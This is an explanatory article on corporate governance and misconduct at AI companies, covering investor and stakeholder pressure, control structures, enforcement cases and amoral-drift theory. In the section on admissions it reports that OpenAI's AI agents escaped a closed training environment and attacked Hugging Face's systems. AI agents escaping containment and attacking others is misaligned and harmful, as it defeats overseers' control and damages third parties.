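# Misconduct by AI companies: pressure from shareholders, pressure from stakeholders, and what corporate governance can do

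## What counts as misconduct by an AI company, and who can press it?

Corporate governance is the rules and customs that determine who runs a company, in whose interest, and who can stop them. It became a public issue in artificial intelligence (AI) in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within five days.

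The debate centres on six American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each began with a declared public mission. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI company xAI in 2026. Building advanced AI is expensive. Meta alone forecast capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Those who supply money, labour and computing power expect something in return, as do customers, and any of them can press a company toward misconduct or away from it.

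### Four kinds of misconduct

Misconduct means breaking the law, deceiving investors, users or the public, secretly breaking a public safety promise, or knowingly exposing others to serious risk for gain. One case can involve several of these. In March 2026 a New Mexico court found Meta liable under the state's consumer protection law and imposed a $375 million penalty, determining that it had made misleading statements about safety and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. This account comes from Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety* (2026), a press release by a group then campaigning against Meta's management. The case concerned Meta's social networks, not its AI models, but the same people run both.

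AI companies write their own safety promises, and most publish them in a framework that describes the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have before release. A company misleads the public if it skips a promised test and keeps quiet, because outsiders go on relying on a safeguard that no longer exists. It does not mislead them if it announces weaker rules and then follows them, however bad the new rules are. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release it. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore break no promise by that act alone.

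Knowing exposure to risk is the hardest category of misconduct to apply, because every developer of advanced AI knows of some danger. Anthropic told investors before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Such a disclosure is not misconduct. A company commits this kind of misconduct when its managers know of a specific and serious danger, could reduce it at reasonable cost, and go ahead without doing so to save money. People will disagree about what counts as "serious" and "reasonable", and proof of what managers knew is usually in documents that only a court can force a company to release.

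The definition excludes mistakes, such as when careful testers miss a flaw and the model then does harm. The mistake becomes misconduct if managers learn of the flaw and hide it. The definition also excludes lawful choices that critics dislike. For example, OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, which had described AI that "safely benefits humanity". Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, treats the deletion as a significant shift. It may well be one, but OpenAI made the change in a tax form open to public inspection, and rewording a mission is not in itself deceptive.

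Some of the worst things an AI company could do might be legal, open and sincerely meant, and this narrow definition would exclude them. But a wider definition would settle in advance whether pressure for profit leads to misconduct. If every profitable decision that critics deplore counted as misconduct, pressure for profit would be pressure for misconduct by definition.

### Shares, boards and duties

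A share is a unit of ownership that carries a claim on the company's profits and usually a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it is run for. In an ordinary American company that means the shareholders, who enforce the duty by voting and suing. The duty constrains directors most when someone offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they thought him the wrong owner for a public square, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

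Unless the company is being sold, directors have far more freedom than people tend to suppose. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the rule largely protects directors who consider the interests of people other than shareholders, even in an ordinary company. The rule equally protects directors who ignore those interests. It covers only claims against directors over their business decisions, so it gives the company no defence against a regulator or an injured user.

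A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both PBCs, and their boards decide how much weight each interest gets.

None of these arrangements removes the externality, a cost that a company's activity puts on people who have no part in the decision. Pollution is the textbook case. For AI the cost is mostly a risk, and a calculation with invented numbers shows the difficulty.

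### A two-week delay for testing

Suppose a company could delay a new model for two weeks of further tests, at a cost of $50 million. The tests would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm, of which the company would pay a tenth. The delay would prevent $100 million of expected harm (0.01 × $10 billion), twice what it costs, but would save the company only $10 million in expected payments. A company that counts only its own money expects to lose $40 million by waiting, so it releases the model at once.

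Let *c* be the cost of the precaution, *p* the reduction in the chance of harm, *H* the size of the harm and *s* the share of the harm that the company pays for. Society gains from the precaution when *c* is less than *pH*, but the company gains only when *c* is less than *spH*. Here, any precaution that costs between $10 million and $100 million would benefit society but lose the company money. The case for delay is probably stronger than this calculation implies, because some of the company's lost $50 million would be sales that go to a rival, which is no loss to society.

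A company may pay for only a little of the harm it causes because victims cannot prove who caused it, or because the harm exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay. Anthropic warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

Releasing the model at once would be misconduct if the managers had the 1% estimate and went ahead to save $50 million, because they would be knowingly exposing others to serious risk for gain. If nobody had worked out the risk, the release would be a mistake, perhaps a careless one. That difference gives managers an unhealthy reason not to assess the risk. Directors who chose to delay the release with care and no conflict of interest could rely on the business judgment rule, so fear of losing a lawsuit is not the main pressure on them to release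 early.

The $40 million is also a rough measure of how much pressure it would take to change the company's decision. Anyone who can add more than that to the cost of an untested release, through a fine, a cancelled contract or the loss of staff, makes delay the better financial choice. Pressure that makes delay more expensive favors releasing without the tests.

### Who can press a company, and how

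Investors can vote, sue, sell their shares or refuse new money, and their money often gives them more influence than their votes. In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition, Mint reports, that the sum would become debt unless the company became a more conventional business with no cap on profits. Other investors ask for restraint. In May 2026 Proxy Impact and 13 co-filers, who together held $800 million of Meta stock, asked Meta's board to study tying executives' pay to child safety. Their stake was about 0.05% of the company, which was worth about $1.7 trillion according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Shareholders had raised child safety for years, and management had resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic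 leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which suggests that the shareholders were right about the financial risk as well as the risk to children.

Employees can resign, or threaten to. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving together for Microsoft to get Altman back. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* adds that many of them held valuable shares, or rights to shares, in the company. Six months later Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, resigned in protest at the company's direction under Altman. He said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and went to Anthropic.

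Suppliers can withhold the computing power a developer needs to train its models and serve them to customers. Anthropic disclosed its reliance on a limited number of cloud providers and suppliers as a vulnerability, Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports. One supplier, SpaceX, is also a competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for three years, about $45 billion in all, for capacity at a data centre in Tennessee, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

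Users can switch to a competitor. A single member of the public has little influence, but a large business customer has a lot. Two customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Total revenue was almost $4.6 billion, so those two customers accounted for more than $1 billion.

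Governments can pass laws, prosecute, sue and bargain. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year before it restructured in October 2025. According to Stokel-Walker, California's agreement explicitly authorized a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit to halt a model's release. Governments are also customers. The United States government provides a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, according to Semafor, so a dispute with officials can lead to lost business as well as legal action.

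Rivals have no vote and no contract to cancel, but they put pressure on a company not to wait. A competitor that launches during the two weeks of testing takes customers, and perhaps staff. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked in the Boston 25 News article whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their guardrails as Chinese models with fewer restrictions gain ground. She did not say that either company had done so.

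People who neither use a company's products nor own its shares have none of these means and can press the company only through a government or a court. Many of those who bear the $10 billion of harm in the testing example could be in this position.

### Who controls the main developers

Control means the power to choose the directors, who in turn choose the chief executive. In early December 2026 it lay as follows.

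- OpenAI: the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints, and can replace at any time, every director of the for-profit company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
- Anthropic: seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects three of seven directors and nominates a fourth, whom a committee that the founders will probably control must approve (Boston 25 News describes the terms).
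- Google DeepMind: it belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about 52.7% of the votes.
- Meta: Mark Zuckerberg held 60.6% of the votes on 13.4% of the shares at the start of October, CNA reports.
- Microsoft: nobody has control; each share carries one vote, and the largest holder, the fund manager Vanguard, had 8.2% of them in Observer's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Voting Stake Renders Shareholders Powerless* (2023).
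- SpaceX, including xAI: Musk has roughly 85% of the votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

Of the six, then, only Microsoft has a board that outside investors could vote out by joining forces.

### Did the companies guard against the wrong group?

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately limited their shareholders' power. Their founders feared what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift, the gradual loss of a company's social aims under market pressure, and thought directors would make safer decisions if investors could not threaten them.

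*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks whether the companies were "solving for the wrong variable". It argues that the danger comes from superstakeholders, the employees and suppliers whom a company cannot do without and who also have a large stake in its profits. Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023. Investors had no power to elect the board, but Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and employees with equity overturned the board's dismissal of Altman within days. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The episode therefore shows that superstakeholders could defeat an insulated board, but it isn't evidence that they defeated a safety measure.

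Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that investors' votes were themselves a check, and that companies that remove them rely on the good intentions of a few founders.

These views lead to different expectations about the two-week delay. If shareholders are the main source of pressure, a board they cannot remove should be more willing to give up the $40 million. If superstakeholders are the main source, that board will still hurry, because staff paid in shares and a cloud provider with a stake lose from the delay as other owners do. If Whitehead is right, the decision will depend on the founder, and nobody will be in a position to object when the founder chooses badly.

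## How much misconduct by AI companies has been established?

Nobody appears to have counted how often each kind of company breaks the law, deceives people or secretly drops a safety promise, so these expectations are hard to test. The public record contains a few convictions and court rulings, more settlements, some admissions by companies, many allegations that no court has decided, and several scorecards that outsiders compile from published documents. A guilty plea establishes what the defendant admits, but a settlement is much weaker evidence, because most settlements include no admission and a defendant may pay to end a weak case that would cost more to fight.

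### Deceiving investors about AI

"AI washing" means exaggerating or inventing what a company's AI can do. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares, brings civil cases over it and federal prosecutors bring criminal ones, both under ordinary fraud law.

The best-proven case is that of Kubient, an advertising company that sold KAI, software that supposedly used AI to detect fake views of online adverts. In the documents for its public share offering, Kubient stated that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, Kubient had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a prison sentence of a year and a day (Quinn Emanuel, *The First Real Test*, 2026).

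Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled with the SEC in March 2024. Delphia had advertised AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC found the claims false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

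GenesisAI, a start-up with a marketplace for AI models, settled with the SEC in August 2026. The SEC alleged that the marketplace was never commercially viable and that the waiting list of customers did not exist (Legal 500, *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims*, 2026). The company had raised more than $5.3 million and settled for a little over $100,000 (Perera, *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering*, 2026). That is about 2% of the money raised, which seems a weak deterrent.

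The case of Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, is still open. He raised more than $40 million for a shopping app that he told investors used AI to complete purchases "without human intervention". Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. They charged him in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and the SEC also sued him. He pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first of its kind to head for trial, with a status hearing due on 5 November.

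Investors are the victims in these cases, and the motive is to attract them. In amoral drift, by contrast, shareholders gain from harm to other people. Nate's investors had every reason to want the truth, and a stronger right to inspect the company might have protected them. AI washing is therefore evidence that the need to raise money can lead managers to lie, but not that giving shareholders more power makes a company less honest. None of these defendants builds advanced models. The SEC, under earlier leadership, called one such case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords", which describes most of them.

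### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest payment by a main developer over its AI settled a copyright lawsuit about books. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. He held that the exception did not cover the millions of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a permanent library. Three months later, before a trial over those copies, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It admitted no liability.

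The payment equals about a third of Anthropic's revenue for 2025. No jury reached a verdict, but the settlement is better evidence of lawbreaking than the Delphia or GenesisAI settlements because the judge had already rejected the main defence. Anthropic took and copied the books even though it was a public benefit corporation whose founders had left OpenAI over safety.

### Admissions and open cases at the main developers

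In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a closed training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The disclosure establishes that the attack happened but not what managers knew beforehand, so it does not show whether the attack was misconduct. California's attorney general has opened an investigation. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

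These inquiries appear in the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after its restructuring to argue that OpenAI has failed. It is therefore more useful for learning which inquiries are pending than for judging whether OpenAI did wrong. The *Report Card* also reports that ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Sam Altman's business dealings, because he holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Such stakes are a conflict of interest, but they become misconduct only if he or the company deceived directors or investors about them.

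Other undecided matters include suits by the families of ChatGPT users, and official inquiries into Meta's rules for its chatbots and into sexualized images made with xAI's Grok.

### Scorecards of voluntary promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies that no law enforces, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13.3%.

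A zero in this study means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a company has good reason not to publish how it guards them. Apart from a commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence.

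The points can mislead too, because Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In 2026 the New Mexico court found that Meta had concealed what it knew about this exploitation.

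At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits set in advance. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not kept the promise to publish, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is a plain breach, but this report does not count it as misconduct because it was open.

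It is hard to hold companies to the twelve frameworks that did appear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores rate the written text, so they don't show whether a company follows its framework or is careful in practice. The wording matters more for establishing misconduct, because most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and an outsider can hardly prove that a company failed to consider something.

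The newest broad scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other three, xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, failed.

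| Company | Score on the White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | C |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ |
| xAI | not scored | F |

The two rankings nearly agree, but both rest largely on what the companies publish, so they are not independent checks on each other. The index also partly measures agreement with the institute, because companies gain credit for answering its survey, which four of the nine did not do, and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the method did not suit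 its approach.

A bigger limit for detecting misconduct, which the institute acknowledges, is that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company that lied in those reports would get a better grade for it. Even honest reports may contain little information about results. OpenAI had the best score for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and used outside testers, but OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

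The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it with a durable one. The companies made these changes openly, so the changes are not misconduct either, though they may turn out to matter more than most of the frauds described above.

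### Has anyone paid for breaking a published framework?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the EU appears to have penalized any developer for violating its framework.

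The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only since August 2026, so the lack of European cases is weak evidence that developers have complied. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement California's SB 53, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management, gives public bodies the means to check their claims, and is partly meant to produce evidence for later policy.

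The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in that evidence. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. That does not settle whether OpenAI followed its own framework.

Even the maximum fine would be small compared with the money at stake. The company in the earlier example expects to save $40 million by skipping two weeks of tests before releasing its model. California would have to prove more than 40 violations for the fines alone to exceed that saving.

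### Why the record cannot yield a rate

The rate of misconduct is the number of companies that commit it divided by the number that could, but the record contains only cases that someone discovered and proved. If *N* companies could commit misconduct, a share *m* of them do, and each case has a chance *d* of being discovered and proved, the record will contain about *N* × *m* × *d* cases.

Suppose that 20 of 100 listed companies and 20 of 100 private ones deceive their investors. If *d*, the share of misconduct that gets established, is one half for listed companies and one twentieth for private ones, the record will contain ten cases at listed companies and one at a private company. Listed companies will look ten times worse, although the two groups behave identically. These numbers are invented, but *d* probably does differ a great deal between the groups, since listed companies must publish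 audited accounts and private ones need not.

A private company can hide even a conviction, so counts of convictions can be too low. According to Axios' *AI startup CEO kept doing deals after secret fraud plea* (2026), the start-up AppliedAI announced $55 million of funding in July 2025, after its chief executive had secretly pleaded guilty to fraud, and then raised more. One of its early investors had no right to information about the company.

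The count also depends on who investigates and what powers they have. The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September, while private investors kept suing at a steady pace. Two of the three SEC cases concerned sham trading platforms, probably run from overseas, whose AI did not exist, and it is doubtful whether these platforms should count as AI companies.

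Private suits are no better a measure of misconduct. In March 2026 a court dismissed a suit in which investors accused iLearningEngines, a seller of AI-based business software, of reporting false revenue. The court held that the investors had not adequately alleged false statements or intent, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that defended the former chief executive. Three weeks later prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing him and the former finance chief of inventing "virtually all" of the company's customers and revenue, Carrier Management (2026) reported. A jury may acquit them, but the dismissal did not settle whether the company had reported false revenue.

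Lawsuits and inquiries are concentrated on the best-known companies, which have the most users, the most money to pay damages and the most journalists watching them. One case also supplies material for the next. Many of the details about Altman's outside stakes became public because Elon Musk's suit against him and OpenAI forced the release of documents. Companies that have not been sued keep such documents private, and so appear to have behaved better.

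Whether misconduct is found also depends on who the victim is. The SEC exists to protect investors, so it looks for lies told to them. No American agency has the job of checking whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised, so a secretly broken safety promise, the kind of misconduct most particular to AI companies, is also the least likely to be found. Employees would often be the only witnesses, and companies have given them reasons to stay silent. OpenAI's old exit agreements put departing employees' equity at risk if they criticized the company, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has actively enforced an agreement of this kind.

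## Why would investors push a company toward harm they dislike?

There are no rates of misconduct to compare, so the case against shareholder pressure relies on an economic theory and on studies of other industries. The theory has to explain why shareholders would push a company toward harm when most of them are ordinary people, or funds that invest for them, and few want a company to hurt anyone.

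### Friedman's case for profit

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that executives work for a company's owners and should run it as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires, at a cost to the company, is spending the shareholders' money if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise and the workers' if wages fall. Friedman called this a tax imposed by someone voters had not elected. He also doubted that executives would spend the money well, since skill in making a product does not make anyone an expert on inflation or poverty.

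This doctrine does not excuse most misconduct. Friedman limited the pursuit of profit to "open and free competition without deception or fraud", so a company that lies about its AI breaks his rule. The hard case is a harm that the law permits. In the earlier example, two more weeks of testing would cost a company a net $40 million and spare other people $90 million of expected harm. Friedman would have the executive release the model without the extra testing, and leave it to the government to require the tests or make the company pay for the harm.

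He allowed sole owners to be as generous as they like, because they spend their own money. The founders who control AI companies do not fit that exception well. Mark Zuckerberg owns only 13.4% of Meta, so about 87 cents of every dollar the company gave up for safety would come from other shareholders.

### Hart and Zingales's reply

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree with Friedman that a company should serve its shareholders, but deny that shareholders want only money. People who pay extra for an electric car or a free-range chicken would presumably like the companies they own to make similar choices. Hart and Zingales therefore argue that directors should pursue shareholders' welfare, which includes their concern for others, and not just the share price.

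The disagreement depends on whether a harm can be separated from the profit it brings. Friedman is right about corporate charity, because the company can pay out the money and let each shareholder give it away. But some Walmart shareholders objected to its sale of high-capacity magazines, the kind used in mass killings, and they could not use a dividend to undo a shooting. Not selling the magazines would cost less than trying to repair the harm. A catastrophic AI accident is probably similar, since shareholders could not use the $50 million saved on testing to reverse it.

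Hart and Zingales give each shareholder a weight, *λ*, between 0 and 1, for how much she cares about a dollar of harm to others compared with a dollar of her own. If she feels responsible for the decision, she prefers the less harmful option when *λ* is greater than the profit it gives up divided by the harm it prevents. The two-week delay for testing would give up $40 million in profit to prevent $90 million in harm, so shareholders would approve it if the median voter's *λ* were above about 0.44.

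### Why the same shareholder votes no and then sells

Amoral drift begins when shareholders who would vote against causing a harm sell their shares to someone who will cause it. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow Hart and Zingales's model.

Suppose a woman owns $1 million of shares in a company worth $1 billion. Polluting would raise the company's value to $1.15 billion and do $400 million of damage to other people. A buyer who cares only about money offers $1.1 billion for the company and plans to pollute. She would gain $100,000 from the deal. Her share of the damage would be $400,000, and with a *λ* of 0.75 she would feel $300,000 of guilt if her choice decided whether the sale went through.

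Suppose first that the shareholders vote on the offer. Her vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split. In that case, voting yes would gain her $100,000 but cause her guilt equivalent to losing $300,000. Otherwise, her vote affects neither her money nor her guilt. So she votes no, however unlikely a tie may be. If most shareholders are like her, the company stays clean.

Now suppose the buyer skips the vote and offers to buy each holder's shares directly, whether or not enough others sell. He says that once he owns more than half, he will force out everyone who refused, paying barely over $1 million for a stake like hers. If she sells and the bid fails, she has $1.1 million and can buy her shares back for $1 million. If she sells and the bid succeeds, she has $1.1 million, while a holder who refused gets barely over $1 million for the same stake. Either way, selling leaves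 her about $100,000 better off.

Her expected guilt is lower when she sells, because her sale probably won't decide the outcome. If the chance that it does is 1 in 100, which is high for such a small stake, her expected guilt is $3,000, so she sells and comes out $97,000 ahead. Let *G* be her gain, *R* her guilt if she is responsible and *q* the chance that her choice is decisive. She votes no when *R* is greater than *G*, but she sells when *G* is greater than *qR*. In this example, she would refuse to sell only if *q* were above one in three. The other shareholders reason the same way and sell. The buyer makes $50 million, and the public bears $400 million of damage that most of the sellers would have voted to prevent.

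A buyer who wanted to reverse the process would lose $150 million, because he would pay $1.15 billion for the polluting company and own a clean one worth $1 billion. Everyone who would like to see that happen would rather someone else took the loss, so no one does it. Boards can also anticipate a hostile bid, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that a board that wants to keep its job may choose to pollute before any bidder appears.

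The argument depends heavily on the assumption that people feel guilty only about what they decide. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might be calling, which suggests that people avoid moral choices. They concede that shareholders who followed Kant, and acted only as they would want everyone to act, would refuse the polluter's offer. But they add that most of economics would have to change if people generally reasoned that way.

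### How much of this reaches AI companies?

Hart and Zingales themselves say the unrestricted takeover market no longer exists. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, have made it difficult to force out reluctant shareholders at a much lower price. Many boards can also use a poison pill, which makes a hostile purchase so expensive that the bidder has to win a vote first. But they think directors and fund managers still mistakenly believe that the law obliges them to maximize the share price.

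A hostile bid is also nearly impossible at five of the six main AI developers, because founders or a nonprofit foundation hold the decisive votes. Investors have put pressure on these companies mainly through the terms of new funding, as they did in OpenAI's late 2024 round. An investor who turns down a popular round over safety concerns will see someone else take the place, so refusing may feel pointless, just as refusing to sell shares to a hostile bidder does.

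Hart and Zingales consider several ways for a founder to keep a company clean. Giving the founder extra votes creates other governance problems. A mission written into the charter would be hard to enforce in court. A board that picks its own successors works well in charities, but in a business it also protects incompetent managers. They prefer letting shareholders vote on broad policy questions, the opposite of what OpenAI and Anthropic chose.

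### Injuries, pollution and nursing homes

If the theory is right, listed companies should care less about the harm they do than private ones. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, tested this by comparing the greenhouse gas emissions of listed and private American companies from 2007 to 2016, allowing for industry, location, year and many characteristics of the firm. Independent private firms were less likely to pollute and less likely to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. The result on penalties is more relevant to misconduct, because penalties are for breaking rules, while most emissions are legal.

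In the same study, however, private firms backed by investment funds polluted no less than listed ones, so being private was not enough to reduce pollution. Among listed firms, those with more mutual fund ownership and larger boards emitted less, which Shive and Forster take as a sign that closer oversight may reduce harm.

Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel studied a more direct form of market pressure, the profit forecasts that stock analysts publish. When eBay missed a quarterly forecast by a penny, its shares fell 22%. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), their post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms that just met or barely beat their forecasts had injury rates about 12% higher than other firms. Another account of the study, reposted by Metroforensics (2017), says the sample was 35,350 yearly records of individual workplaces belonging to 868 firms, from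 2002 to 2011.

Injuries rose most where these firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, or had got more output from each worker. A rush of orders could explain some of this without any market pressure, because busy factories both earn more and have more injuries. Still, the link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised the firm's insurance costs more, and where the firm relied on government contracts that a poor safety record could put at risk. This is consistent with the earlier formula, in which a company takes more care when it bears a larger share of the harm.

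Analysts can also restrain companies. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, especially where internal governance was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Managers also talked about safety more often on calls with investors when more analysts were listening. Forecasts still give managers a target to meet, but an analyst who knows the company may notice how they meet it.

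The most serious results come from nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which raise money from investors to buy companies and usually aim to resell them within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of individual patients on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The homes began to admit lower-risk patients after the purchase, so a simple comparison of death rates would have understated the harm. The researchers used a statistical method that separates the effect of the home from the effect of who chooses it, and found that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the effect at 10%, or 20,150 deaths over twelve years. The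 estimate applies to patients who might have gone to either a private equity home or another one, and the researchers conclude that the harm fell on a subset of patients.

This is strong evidence that owners who want high returns can cause serious harm, but weak evidence for amoral drift, because a private equity firm controls the nursing home outright and cannot tell itself that its choice made no difference. The nursing home and pollution data together suggest that what owners want matters more than whether the company is publicly traded. It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Injuries, emissions and deaths in care are frequent enough for researchers to count, but the worst AI accidents have not happened, and managers can ignore a rare danger for years before they suffer any consequences.

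### If directors serve everyone, whom do they answer to?

In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that companies should serve everyone they affect. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita's *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) as one side of the debate. Bebchuk and Tallarita object that directors told to serve everyone are accountable to no one. Such directors can excuse falling profits by saying they were protecting workers, and excuse harm to workers by pointing to the shareholders. In the testing example, they could defend the delay as good for the public and the early release as good for customers, so no decision would ever count as a failure. And since only shareholders can vote and sue, the other groups could not enforce the promise. Fried and Reiter make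 a related criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali have defended stakeholder governance in a published response. One answer to the objection is that it overstates how accountable ordinary directors are. Because of the business judgment rule, giving directors a wider duty takes away little that shareholders could have enforced in court. This answer does not cover the right to vote directors out, which ordinary shareholders have and OpenAI's investors lack.

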